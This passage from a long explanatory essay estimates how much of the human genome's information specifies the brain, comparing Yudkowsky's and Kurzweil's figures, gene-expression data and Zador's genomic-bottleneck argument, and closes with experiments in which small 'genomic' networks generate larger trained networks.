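That calculation is too generous because it assumes that selection ranks individuals perfectly, when in nature many deaths are due to luck. But it is enough to refute a ceiling of 25 megabytes. Yudkowsky added a note withdrawing his 25-megabyte calculation and asking readers not to cite it. Sequence comparisons suggest 21 to 31 megabytes, so people who repeat his figure may be roughly right, but his argument doesn't support it.

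Hledík and colleagues reached a compatible result for maintenance, though they couldn't prove a general limit. Under strong selection, a population can maintain about (ln 2)/*μ* bits for each unit of *C*. For human beings that is about 69 million bits, or 9 megabytes, which resembles Yudkowsky's ceiling because it too falls in proportion to the error rate. Under weak selection the figure rises to

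*N*/(*μ*(1 + 4*Nμ*))

which for a population of 10,000 is about a trillion bits, far more than the genome could store. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals had 1,000 sites each, and a good variant at any site raised fitness by 1%. Selection barely affected any single site, adding about 0.09 bits there, but together the sites held 88 bits at a cost of only 0.0012 bits per generation.

This complicates the estimate of the functional fraction, because comparisons between species find letters that selection protects strongly enough to leave a visible mark but could miss information spread thinly over the rest of the genome. Nobody has measured how much information the other 2.8 billion letters carry, but if each carried a hundredth of a bit, they would add 3.5 megabytes.

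### The human line since the split from chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly 6.5 million years ago. At 26 years per generation, selection has had about 250,000 generations to add whatever is distinctively human.

| Assumed rate | Bits per generation | Total on the human line |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's estimate | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes |
| log₂(*c*/2), four children per couple | 1 | 31 kilobytes |
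| log₂(*c*/2), sixteen children per couple | 3 | 94 kilobytes |
| *kNC*, with *N* = 10,000 and *C* = 0.03 | 600 | 19 megabytes |

MacKay's rate doesn't appear because it would set no limit here. At that rate, a genome of 100 million bits would run out of bad bits to replace within tens of thousands of generations.

The measured difference is much larger than the slower rates allow. The draft chimpanzee genome of 2005 differed from the human one at about 35 million letters, or 1.2% of the letters that researchers could align. About half of these changes, 17.5 million, happened on the human line. Listing them would take about nine bits for each position and 1.6 for each new letter, or 23 megabytes in total. At one bit per generation, selection could have written 250,000 bits, less than a seven-hundredth of that. A new mutation that spreads to everyone in a population of 10,000 people, with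 20,000 copies of the genome, gains 14 bits, so 250,000 bits is enough for about 17,500 such mutations, or one in a thousand of the changes observed on the human line.

Luck can explain most of the changes without selection. A mutation with no effect on fitness can become universal by luck, and in a population with *N* copies of the genome its chance of doing so is 1/*N*. If each copy acquires *m* new mutations of this kind per generation, the population acquires *Nm*, and the number that will eventually become universal is *Nm* × 1/*N*, or *m*. A child's 70 to 150 new mutations are spread over two copies, so *m* is at most 35 to 75. Over 250,000 generations, luck alone would produce 9 to 19 million changes. The observed 17.5 million is near the top of that range, probably because some of the differences already existed as variation in the common ancestor.

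The functional fraction of the genome supports the same conclusion. If a tenth of the genome is functional and the 17.5 million changes fell at random, about 1.75 million would have fallen in functional DNA, and selection will have removed many of those. A list of 1.75 million changes takes 2.3 megabytes. That is a reasonable upper limit on how much single-letter changes have altered functional DNA in the human line, and it doesn't depend on any speed limit. Selection must have written less than this, since many functional sites work equally well with more than one letter.

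Complete genomes of six other ape species, published in 2025, made the difference look much larger. Depending on the species, 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in another, with humans and chimpanzees near the low end. The draft genomes had left out much of this DNA, which consists largely of repeats and duplicated stretches. It adds far less information than its length suggests. If a copying error duplicates a stretch of 100,000 letters, about 80 bits can record where the stretch came from, how long it is and where the copy landed, while spelling it out would take 200,000 bits. Duplications can still matter because they sometimes create new genes, but most of the unmatched DNA shows no sign of selection.

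Worden applies his limit to the brain by assuming 100 million generations of animals with brains and a tenth of a bit per generation for the brain's share. This gives at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, for the design of any animal brain. The human brain did most of its growing in the last 2 million years, less than 1% of the time brains have been evolving. Worden concludes that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, and that the human brain has more circuits rather than different ones. The physicist Michael Nielsen similarly uses the comparison with chimpanzees to argue that intelligence may rest on a simple algorithm. Worden's percentage depends on his speed limit, which the work on recombination has undermined. His broader conclusion is still plausible, because 2 million years is a short time to build complex structures whose parts depend on each other.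 His objections to MacKay are strongest for such structures.

### Why children don't inherit more knowledge

Children have to learn much that their parents already knew, which is odd if genomes have room to spare. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has attributed this to a "genomic bottleneck", and suggested that it made people more capable, because children who inherited more knowledge would have been worse at novel tasks. John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, disagreed in an online discussion. He pointed out that most of the genome is junk, so its size can't be what limits inherited knowledge. He argued that if inheriting more information had improved fitness, the genome would have evolved to hold it.

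Another participant replied that junk shows only that storing DNA takes few resources. Useful DNA also needs selection to keep removing errors from it. Wentworth accepted this but argued that a gene survives if its benefit outweighs the errors in that gene, no matter how many other genes there are. The counterargument was that all genes share a limited amount of selection, log₂ *n* bits when each individual has *n* children and one survives. That is essentially Yudkowsky's argument from 2007, and it fails for the same reason, because in a sexual species one death can remove errors from many genes. Wentworth's view is closer to the simulation results, at least under weak selection. When Hledík and colleagues made selection strong, the sites interfered with one another, and the population kept less information than the same number of independent sites would have.

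A different explanation is that DNA affects the mind too indirectly to specify it in detail. Genes act by steering development, so they might be able to make a child more interested in people but not teach it to add. Some participants objected that animals inherit specific behaviours, such as deer walking soon after birth. But an inherited behaviour can be simpler than it looks. One participant believed that captive beavers chew wood for no purpose, which would suggest that they inherit a liking for chewing rather than a plan for a dam.

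The third explanation is that nothing carries knowledge from a parent's brain back into DNA. A woman who works out how to make a better tool can show her daughter, but this doesn't change the DNA in her eggs. The genome can acquire the skill only if mutations favour it by chance and their carriers have more children. *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* (Krakauer, 2011) describes selection as a channel that carries information from the environment to the genome at a limited rate, a limit organisms can get around by learning. In Worden's fish example, four bits with a 2% advantage took 130 generations to reach half the population. For humans, 130 generations is more than 3,000 years, which is far too slow for most of what people know.

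Ngo thought all three obstacles contribute, though he agreed with Wentworth that the burden of a large genome is probably not the main one. He added that he would be wrong if inheriting more knowledge wasn't very useful. Stone toolmaking, which came up in the discussion, is a good test. People and their ancestors made stone tools for more than 2 million years, long enough for even slow selection to build in some of the technique, yet modern people have to learn it. The lack of a route from brain to DNA can't explain that by itself. Either genes can't easily specify such a skill, or children who could copy an adult had little to gain from being born with it.

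## How much of the genome concerns the brain

The tens of megabytes in the functional genome specify the whole body, including the liver, skin and immune system. The brain's share ranges from less than 1% of genes to more than 80%, depending on which genes count as concerning it. A gene could count because brain cells use it, because they use it more than other cells do, or because people with a damaged copy have abnormal brains.

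### Genes that brain cells use

A gene is active in a tissue if the cells there copy it into RNA. Researchers measure this by extracting the RNA from a sample and counting the copies from each gene. The Human Protein Atlas is a Swedish project that maps gene activity across the body. *The human brain proteome*, from that project, counts a gene as active if it supplies at least about one in a million of the RNA copies. By that threshold, 15,331 of 20,162 protein-coding genes, or 76%, were active in the brain in version 23 of the atlas.

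Writers often put the share of genes active in the brain above 80%, and some datasets support that. Version 22 of the Human Protein Atlas had 82%. In *Global gene expression profiling of healthy human brain*, Negi and Guda (2017) used the Allen Brain Atlas, a public collection of measurements from donated brains, and found that 84% of genes were active in at least one of 190 brain structures. The 80% in *Brain transcriptome atlases* (2016) comes from the Allen Institute's work on mice. *The Brain resource*, also from the Human Protein Atlas, analyses regional differences using 17,832 genes, which would be 88%. Finer sampling tends to raise the total. If only one small cluster of cells uses a gene, a large sample can dilute its RNA below the threshold.

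Stricter definitions give much smaller numbers, and these also depend on the data and methods.

| Protein-coding genes | Version 22 | Version 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the brain | 16,465 (82%) | 15,331 (76%) |
| More active in the brain than elsewhere | 2,685 (13%) | 2,197 (11%) |
| At least four times as active in the brain as in any other tissue | 525 (2.6%) | 475 (2.4%) |
| Active only in the brain | 202 (1.0%) | 97 (0.5%) |

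A more recent count by the Human Protein Atlas, in *The Tissue and Cell Specific Proteome*, found 2,227 genes that are more active in the brain than elsewhere, still 11%. For 475 of them, the brain's RNA level is at least four times that of any other tissue. Another 439 have a similarly high level in a small group of tissues that includes the brain. For the remaining 1,313, the brain's level is at least four times the average of the other tissues. The factor of four is arbitrary. *Defining the Human Brain Proteome Using Transcriptomics and Antibody-Based Profiling* (Sjöstedt, Fagerberg and colleagues, 2015) required a factor of five, measured only the frontal cortex, and found 571 genes, about 3%.

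These counts are a poor guide to how complicated an organ is. The testis has 932 genes that are at least four times as active there as in any other tissue, about twice as many as the brain has. The Human Protein Atlas attributes this to the specialised process of making sperm. The samples also come mainly from adults, so the list could miss a gene that guides axons in the embryo and then becomes inactive, even if it is essential to the brain's wiring.

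### Genes whose damage disturbs the brain

Another approach is to look for genes that cause disorders when they fail. In 2020, Joanna Kaplanis, Kaitlin Samocha and colleagues published an analysis of 31,058 people with developmental disorders, most of whom had some form of intellectual disability or delay. They compared each person's DNA with that of both parents to find new mutations, then looked for genes with more damaging new mutations than expected by chance. They tied 285 genes to the disorders and estimated that more than 1,000 others had yet to be found. Together, these would make up a little over 6% of protein-coding genes.

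Some of these genes act far from the brain. Children with phenylketonuria have two faulty copies of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid phenylalanine, mostly in the liver. Without treatment, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the developing brain. A diet low in phenylalanine prevents most of the harm. The gene affects how the brain develops, but it doesn't specify any of the brain's structure.

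The method also misses genes. If embryos die without a gene, few patients with a severe defect in it will reach a clinic. If two genes can do the same job, losing one may have no visible effect. Someone with a variant that makes them slightly worse at recognising faces is unlikely to see a doctor about it. The 6% therefore includes genes that only keep the brain healthy as well as genes that build it, and leaves out an unknown number of both.

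### Regulatory sequences in the developing brain

All these percentages are shares of genes, but most of the functional letters in the genome lie outside protein-coding sequence. The brain's share of genes is therefore a poor estimate of its share of the information unless its share of regulatory DNA is about the same.

Chengyu Deng, Sean Whalen and colleagues tested regulatory DNA directly in 2024, using 102,767 stretches that are accessible in the cells of the developing cortex. They attached each stretch to a test gene and put the combined DNA into cells from human cortex at mid-pregnancy. Of these stretches, 46,802 raised the test gene's activity. At about 270 letters each, they add up to 12.6 million letters, 0.4% of the genome or the equivalent of 4% of its functional letters. The experiment covered one part of the brain at one stage, so the total for the whole brain must be larger.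 On the other hand, a stretch can raise a gene's activity in a test without mattering to the organism, and many letters can change harmlessly even in a stretch that does matter.

Older work on mice suggests that much of the best-preserved regulatory DNA concerns the brain. Len Pennacchio and colleagues (2006) chose 167 human sequences that had changed extremely little during evolution and tested them in mouse embryos, using a marker gene that stains the cells where it is active. For 75 of the sequences, the marker appeared in a consistent pattern, and most of those patterns included part of the developing nervous system. They looked at only one day of development, and such extreme conservation is unusual, so the result can't give a percentage for regulatory DNA in general. But it suggests that 11%, the share of genes that are more active in the adult brain, could greatly understate how much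 of the genome concerns the brain.

Human accelerated regions are a small subset of regulatory DNA that hardly changed in other mammals but picked up many changes on the human line after it split from that of chimpanzees. John Capra and colleagues (2013) assembled 2,649 of them outside protein-coding sequence and predicted that at least 30% are enhancers active during development. They tested 29 in mouse embryos, and 24 worked as enhancers. Many of the regions act in the brain, but one of the best known is active in the embryonic limb.

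These regions hold very little information. They are about 270 letters each and total roughly 700,000 letters, or 0.02% of the genome. If each had ten human changes, recording the position and new letter of each change would take about ten bits per change, or 32 kilobytes for all the regions. These changes could still alter the brain considerably, because a change to one enhancer can make cells divide for longer or switch a gene on somewhere new.

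### One gene in several organs

The gene pax-6 can start the development of an eye. It also helps control how dividing cells in the embryo's forebrain become neurons, and it helps form the pancreatic cells that make hormones to regulate blood sugar. People with one damaged copy usually lack most of the iris, the coloured part of the eye. Some also have a poor sense of smell or trouble controlling their blood sugar. Biologists call it pleiotropy when one gene affects several apparently unrelated traits.

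The human pax-6 protein has 422 amino acids, so its coding sequence has 1,266 letters and holds at most 317 bytes. The brain, the eye and the pancreas all need this gene, so the number of bytes that concern the brain depends on the counting rule. If the gene counts in full for every organ that needs it, the brain gets 317 bytes, but the three organs together get 951, which is more than the gene can hold. Dividing the gene equally among the organs gives the brain 106 bytes, and counting only what no other organ uses gives it none. Each rule could be useful for some purpose, and no experiment could show that one of them is correct.

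Many genes are counted under more than one tissue. The Human Protein Atlas lists 11,035 genes that are more active in some tissue than elsewhere, but its totals for each tissue add up to nearly 17,900. The tissues' shares of these genes therefore sum to 162%.

Regulatory DNA is somewhat easier to divide among organs. Separate enhancers switch pax-6 on in the lens, the pancreas and parts of the brain, so a biologist can assign some of them to one organ even though several use the protein. But many enhancers are active in more than one tissue, and those can't be assigned to a single organ either.

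Activity data can also hide what a gene does in the brain. The HOMER3 gene's protein helps organise the receiving side of synapses, and it is plentiful in the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. The Human Protein Atlas nevertheless classes HOMER3 as having low tissue specificity, because every tissue it analysed uses the gene and the spleen uses a lot of it. For the gene that encodes the hormone vasopressin, activity data instead exaggerate the connection to the brain. Its RNA level there is 748 times that of the next-highest tissue, but the hormone's best-known effect is to make the kidneys retain water.

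### Running cells, building a brain and serving one subject

Dividing the brain's share of the genome by purpose would help with questions about the mind. Some genes keep cells alive, some build and run a nervous system, and some may supply domain-specific content, such as a readiness to attend to faces.

Biologists can only roughly identify the genes that serve general cell functions. Of the genes that version 23 of the Human Protein Atlas sorted by both tissue and brain region, 53% showed no strong preference for any tissue, 33% were more active in some other tissue, and 14% were more active in the brain. The 53% must include most of the genes for burning sugar, copying DNA and building proteins, but it also includes genes with specialised roles in neurons, such as HOMER3. A stricter test counts only genes that have no marked preference and are active in every tissue and cell type. There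 were 1,887 such genes in version 24 of the atlas, but only 595 in its newer count.

Separating domain-specific content from the general construction of a nervous system is even harder. FOXP2, which newspapers called a language gene, is perhaps the best-known candidate for a domain-specific gene. About half the members of three generations of a London family have one damaged copy, and they struggle with the mouth movements of speech and some aspects of grammar. But FOXP2 makes a regulatory protein that is also active in the lungs, gut and heart, and mice without it have abnormal lungs and die within weeks of birth. The mouse protein differs from the human one at only three of 715 amino acids. In the brain, the gene affects circuits that help animals learn sequences of movements. It may have become important for speech because speech depends on such sequences, in which case the gene serves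 a more general kind of learning.

More sequence data wouldn't settle such cases. Suppose newborns look towards faces because one cluster of neurons sends its axons to a particular place. The marker molecules that guide those axons could be the same ones that guide axons all over the brain. A few dozen letters in an enhancer could switch them on in this cluster. A biologist might learn from the DNA which proteins bind to the enhancer, and from experiments which cells use it, but couldn't distinguish it from other wiring instructions until somebody also worked out what the circuit does.

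### Where Kurzweil's 25 megabytes come from

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has offered the best-known estimate of the brain's share. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported the version he gave in 2010:

1. The genome has 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which he rounds to 800 million bytes.
2. Removing redundancies and applying lossless compression reduces this to about 50 million bytes.
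3. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.

He equated the result with a million lines of computer code, which allows 25 bytes per line.

The second step doesn't work as described. Lossless compression of the genome still leaves more than 600 megabytes. Even deleting all the remains of transposable elements, about half the genome, would leave several times 50 megabytes. Reaching 50 would also require discarding most of the other DNA without a known function, but Kurzweil (2007) rejected the label "junk" and said that his compressed total included this DNA. Fifty megabytes is still a reasonable estimate of the genome's functional information. It falls between the 21 to 31 megabytes that 310 million functional letters probably hold and the 78 megabytes they would hold at a full two bits each.

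His figures have also changed. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he put the useful information in the whole genome at 23 million bytes. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he gave 12 million for the brain, about half that total. By 2007, his total for the genome was 50 to 100 million bytes.

Kurzweil didn't explain in any of these places how he arrived at his figure of one half. It is well above the share of genes that are more active in the brain than in other tissues, and well below the share that are active in the brain at all. The mouse experiments on conserved enhancers make the figure more plausible than the gene counts do, but they don't measure how much of the genome concerns the brain.

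The cerebellum holds more than half of the brain's neurons. In 2007, Kurzweil said that only a few genes control it and that its design takes a few tens of thousands of bytes. Version 23 of the Human Protein Atlas lists 64 genes that are at least four times as active in the cerebellum as in any other brain region. If their coding sequences average 1,500 letters, they hold 24 kilobytes, which is similar to Kurzweil's estimate. But this count leaves out their regulatory DNA and the thousands of genes that the cerebellum shares with other regions, including many that it couldn't form without.

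### Where the 7.5 megabytes come from

A smaller figure comes from *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, an edited transcript of an online chat between Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The estimate is Yudkowsky's alone. Alexander had asked him how natural selection differs from gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that trains a neural network. Yudkowsky answered that the main difference is how much information can get through, and gave this calculation:

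750 MB × 10% × 10% = 7.5 MB

The 750 megabytes are 3 billion base pairs at two bits each. The first 10% is the share of the genome left if 90% is junk, and the second is the share of that remainder that holds "neural wiring algorithms". He introduced both percentages with "Let's say" and cited no source for either. The first agrees well with the sequence comparisons. The second happens to be close to the 11% of genes that are more active in the brain than elsewhere, but these are a different group from the genes that wire the brain, because they include genes for running an adult neuron and exclude genes that help build the brain but are more active in other organs. The calculation is separate from the 25 megabytes that Yudkowsky proposed in 2007 and later withdrew, which was a limit on the whole genome.

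Alexander and Yudkowsky didn't settle what the 7.5 megabytes would contain. Yudkowsky argued that they must include anything innate that makes it easier to reason about cheats than about an equivalent puzzle with letters and numbers. In the LessWrong comments on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, several readers doubted that people inherit any such thing. One of them expected the space to hold learning algorithms, the brain's network layout, a reward system, and controls for reflexes and heart rate, much like the code that AI engineers write before training a model. That reader wondered whether Yudkowsky instead imagined millions of individual connection strengths, which would also fit into 7.5 megabytes.

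### A range of bounds

The table below likewise multiplies 775 megabytes by low, middle and high values for the functional fraction and by several values for the brain share, allowing two bits per functional letter.

| Brain share | 8% functional | 10% functional | 12% functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (at least four times as active in the brain as in any other tissue) | 1.2 MB | 1.6 MB | 1.9 MB |
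| 10% (more active in the brain than elsewhere; Yudkowsky's assumption) | 6.2 MB | 7.8 MB | 9.3 MB |
| 50% (Kurzweil's assumption) | 31 MB | 39 MB | 47 MB |
| 75% (active in the brain at all) | 47 MB | 58 MB | 70 MB |

The brain share affects the result most. Raising it from 2% to 75% multiplies the result by more than 37, while raising the functional fraction from 8% to 12% multiplies it by 1.5. Even replacing 8% with ENCODE's 80% would multiply it by ten. Counting 0.5 to 0.8 bits per letter instead of two would divide every entry by 2.5 to 4, so the lowest defensible figure is about 0.3 megabytes. All the entries also rest on the unproven assumption that the brain's share of functional letters equals its share of genes.

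The 75% row works as a safe upper limit on everything inherited that a brain uses. As an estimate of the brain's design, it includes too much general cell machinery, while the 2% row leaves out nearly everything the brain shares with other organs. A brain share between 10% and 50% seems more reasonable for estimating the design. If 10% of the genome is functional and each letter carries 0.5 to 0.8 bits, that share comes to roughly 2 to 16 megabytes. Yudkowsky's figure of 7.5 megabytes falls inside that range, and Kurzweil's 25 is somewhat above it.

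## How a small genome can build a large brain, and what it cannot build

Whether the brain's design takes up 2 megabytes of the genome or 16, that is far too little to list the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" and argued that whatever wiring animals inherit must come from compact rules. A short rule can wire a network of any size, so the mismatch is less restrictive than it may seem. Researchers have since built artificial networks from small "genomes" to test how much ability such rules can provide.

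### Zador's counting argument

A list of connections has to identify the target of each one. With 10^11 neurons to choose from, that takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits. Zador assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron, so 10^14 in all, and the list comes to 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome holds at most 6.2 × 10^9 bits, about 600,000 times too few. (Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly larger than his own figures imply.)

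The calculation leaves out the strength of each synapse, and including it would make the list longer. But the calculation also counts the order in which a neuron's synapses are listed, which doesn't matter, and ignoring that order saves about a quarter of the bits. A larger saving is possible because most axons end fairly close to where they start. If each neuron's 1,000 partners came from 10,000 neighbours, recording them would take about 4,700 bits per neuron, or 4.7 × 10^14 bits for the whole brain. That is still 75,000 times what the genome can hold.

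The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues imagine a table with one yes-or-no entry for every pair of neurons. It would have 302², or about 90,000, entries and take up less than a two-thousandth of the worm's genome. The human genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has almost 300 million times as many neurons.

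| Nervous system | Neurons | Bits to list the wiring | Bits in the genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (Shuvaev and colleagues) | 302 | 9 × 10^4 | 2 × 10^8 |
| Human cortex (Shuvaev and colleagues) | 10^10 | at least 10^15 | 6.2 × 10^9 |
| Human brain (Zador) | 10^11 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 6.2 × 10^9 |
| Human brain, partners chosen from 10,000 neighbours | 10^11 | 4.7 × 10^14 | 6.2 × 10^9 |

The worm's genome has room for a list of its neural connections, but it may contain rules for forming them instead. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) uses a model in which the genes active in two neurons determine whether they connect. Earlier work with that model inferred such rules for one class of the worm's connections.

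The human genome is too small to specify an arbitrary wiring diagram of the brain. A string of 6.2 × 10^9 bits can take 2^(6.2 × 10^9) forms, so if everything else stays the same, genomes of that size can produce at most that many different brains. There are roughly 2^(3.7 × 10^15) possible wiring diagrams, so almost none of them could be produced by such a genome. Even the genome of the marbled lungfish, which Zador notes is over 40 times as large as ours, would be about 15,000 times too small to list every connection in a human brain.

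A small genome could specify the wiring of a large brain if the wiring follows a pattern. Zador's simplest example is the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. This rule produces a grid, and it is as short for a hundred billion neurons as for a hundred. A grid wouldn't make an interesting brain, but it shows that the number of connections alone doesn't determine whether a genome could specify them.

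Zador stresses how little the genome can hold, but he also believes that most animal behaviour is innate. His evidence is the behaviour of young animals, such as colts that walk within hours of birth. Together with the count, this evidence implies that the wiring behind such behaviour has a short description. The count is also compatible with the view that animals learn nearly everything.

### The bound, given a cell and a world

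The description length of a brain depends on what one already has when the description starts. Someone with a complete account of the cell, the person's surroundings and the chance events of development would need only the genome to work out the result. If the genome has *G* bits, then

*K*(brain | cell, surroundings, chance) ≤ *G* + *c*

where *K* is description length, the vertical bar means "given", and *c* is the length of a fixed program that simulates the chemistry. Without anything given, the limit becomes

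*K*(brain) ≤ *G* + *K*(cell) + *K*(surroundings) + *K*(chance) + *c*

This second version sets no useful limit on an adult brain, because describing everything a person has seen and heard would take too many bits. The limit is tighter for a newborn, whose surroundings have been mostly the womb.

Neither version limits how large the product can be or how much work goes into making it. Turing machines provide extreme examples. These are simplified computers with a long tape of 0s and 1s and a few internal states. At each step the machine reads a digit, writes a digit, moves one place left or right, and then either changes state or stops. A busy beaver is a machine that runs for as long as possible on a blank tape before stopping, given its number of states. The five-state busy beaver takes 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 ones on the tape. It has ten rules, one for each combination of state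 and digit, and each rule is one of 24 possibilities, so 46 bits specify the whole machine. The longest-running six-state machine found so far takes 58 bits to specify, and the number of ones it leaves is too large to write out in ordinary notation.

A programmer can't choose what a busy beaver will write, though. The five-state machines number about 6 × 10^13 and can produce at most that many outputs, but there are 2^12,289 possible strings as long as the champion's output. Five-state machines can therefore write almost none of the strings of that length. Natural selection is likewise limited to the brains that short genomes can produce, however large those brains may be.

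Repetition is a more realistic way to get a big brain from a short description. Zador notes that neuroscientists have long speculated that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this circuit has 10,000 neurons and that each connects to 1,000 others within it. Listing those connections takes about 6 megabytes, which would fit into the 2 to 16 megabytes estimated for the brain's design. A million copies would make a cortex of 10^10 neurons. Listing the wiring of every copy separately would take about 6 terabytes, but stating the number of copies adds only 20 bits to the original 6 megabytes.

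One extra byte of instructions for each copy would add a megabyte to the genome. The genome could therefore have room to make the copies differ a little, but not to redesign each one. This seems compatible with the real cortex, where, according to Zador, the areas for seeing and hearing are wired in much the same way, apart from some local peculiarities.

By contrast, if a coin toss decides each of the million possible connections among 1,000 neurons, the resulting table will almost certainly have no description much shorter than a million bits. Accepting an approximate copy hardly shortens the description. One standard method approximates a table by adding up simple patterns, each made by multiplying a list of numbers for the rows by a list for the columns. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, found that a random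 table needs about half as many patterns as it has rows to reach 90% accuracy. For a table with 80 rows and 80 columns, that means 40 patterns of 160 numbers each, or 6,400 numbers, as many as the table contains.

A genome can still specify random wiring through a general rule, such as that each neuron connects to about a tenth of its neighbours. Chance would then determine which neighbours those are, so every individual would have different connections.

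### The environment as a library

The bound takes the surroundings as given, so the genome might be able to rely on them for much of the brain's content. A participant in a 2026 online discussion argued on these grounds that the genome's small size does not constrain evolution much.

The argument starts from data compression. A compressed file can be very short if the program that unpacks it already contains much of the content. For example, two people who own the same encyclopaedia can share an article by sending only its page number. In general, having *y* shortens the description of *x* by *K*(*x*) − *K*(*x* | *y*), which measures how much information the two share. A brain shares a lot of information with the world it has learned about. Evolution therefore only has to describe a way to turn information from the environment into a brain, not the finished brain itself. The participant compared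 this to programming in a language with a huge library of ready-made code, where a few lines can do a lot.

For example, a full description of bears would be extremely long, but nearly every child will form a concept of a bear if parents reliably show their children pictures of bears. Genes that make children look at what their parents point to would then lead to the concept without encoding anything about bears.

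The participant also suggested that evolution could treat structures the brain has already learned as part of the library. Genes active later in childhood might copy one region's circuitry into another, or combine half of one circuit with part of a second. If the cortex has a few hundred regions, nine bits can identify one, so 18 bits could identify the source and destination for a transfer of millions of learned connections. The copying mechanism would take more bits, but many transfers could share it. This is the most speculative part of the argument. One region can train another by sending it signals, but biologists know of no process that copies a learned set of synapses from one place to another.

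Some participants replied that, in this picture, the environment supplies nearly all the information, while the genome contributes a useful start and some guidance about what to learn. The original participant agreed about the amounts of information but thought this description left out too much, because genes can also act on a brain after it has learned something. Another participant compared a newborn's brain to an untrained language model, which would be useless. The reply was that "being taught" may be the wrong description when every child is bound to learn the same thing, and that the lesson could instead be seen as part of how the genome unpacks.

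Part of that disagreement is about words, but the library has practical limits. It becomes available only through experience, so it can't explain how the spiders Zador mentions are ready to hunt at birth. Its contents also have to be the same in every generation. The indigo buntings raised under a false sky inherited a good method for finding north, but they used it to learn the wrong direction.

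Genes might also have trouble locating the right neurons. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, points out that the cells carrying signals out of the eye are in predictable places. Genes could connect those cells to a simple detector for cute faces that triggers a feeling of reward. But the neurons that come to represent a learned concept, such as somebody's social status, may differ from person to person, so genes couldn't find them by location. This is a bigger problem for genetic instructions that refer to a particular concept than for those that refer to a whole brain region.

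One commenter replied to Turner that learned concepts might form in predictable places, because the low-level sensory concepts they build on have known locations. Turner thought he had a decisive counterargument to this. He accepts that people reliably come to value dogs, food and family, but infers that shallow sensory signals and learning are enough to produce those values. The evidence on location is mixed. Zador notes that humans and other primates have a specific cortical area for perceiving faces, though people learn the particular faces they recognise.

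In an interview with Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested a possible way for genes to guide learning without having to find learned concepts. Training an AI model requires a loss function, a formula that scores its errors. Language models mostly use a simple one, which measures how well they predict the next token. Marblestone thinks evolution may have built many loss functions, which apply to different areas of the brain at different stages of development and together form a curriculum. Since each would apply to a whole area, the genome would need to specify only what that area practises and when. This might take few bits, because a formula for scoring errors can be far shorter than a description of the network it trains.

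### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues tested how short a description of a useful network can be by using a small "genomic" network to generate all the connection strengths in a much larger one. In their first test, the larger network was the digit recogniser with about 600,000 parameters.

Every neuron in the large network gets a label of ten binary digits. For an input neuron, the label gives the row and column of its pixel. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and produces one number, the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons sets all the connection strengths in the layer. This loosely imitates development, where molecules on the surfaces of two cells affect whether they connect.

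Shuvaev and colleagues trained the two networks together:

1. They gave the large network random connection strengths and trained it briefly, on 10,000 images of digits.
2. They trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting strengths from the neurons' labels. It was too small to do this exactly, so it had to find regularities.
3. They replaced the large network's strengths with the ones that the genomic network produced.
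4. They went back to the brief training on images, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

Finally, they generated the large network once more and tested it on new images before training it further. They did the same with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and airplanes. Here they used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image.

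| Task | Parameters in the large network | Parameters in the genomic networks | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322× | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038× | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92× | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361× | 56% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths that the genomic network had generated for digits, the score fell to 10%, so the ability depended on which connection had which strength. But the shuffled network then learned much faster than an ordinary one, which suggests that a suitable mix of strong and weak connections is useful by itself.

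The unshuffled networks for photographs began with a large advantage, but from there they learned no faster than a randomly connected network that had been trained to the same level. Evidently, a better start doesn't have to come with faster learning, although animals would benefit from both.

Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that compression would keep a network's generally useful features and drop the rest. The first test did not show this. A network generated to recognise digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network that started from random connection strengths, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers suspected that the digit task was too easy to require general knowledge of images.

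Photographs gave better results. A network that started with strengths learned from photographs needed about one pass through a set of house-number images to learn to read them, compared with about 20 from a random start. Strengths from the genomic networks worked just as well, although those networks contained 92 times fewer numbers. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, while a direct copy needed 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than a random start. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which are useful for many kinds of image, while the last layers are specific to the original categories.

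The method also worked on two Atari games, BeamRider and Space Invaders, in which a network takes the screen as input, chooses moves and learns from its score. The BeamRider network had 3.3 million parameters. When compressed 492-fold, it played almost as well on its first attempt as the fully trained original, and it still played very well when compressed up to about 3,500-fold.

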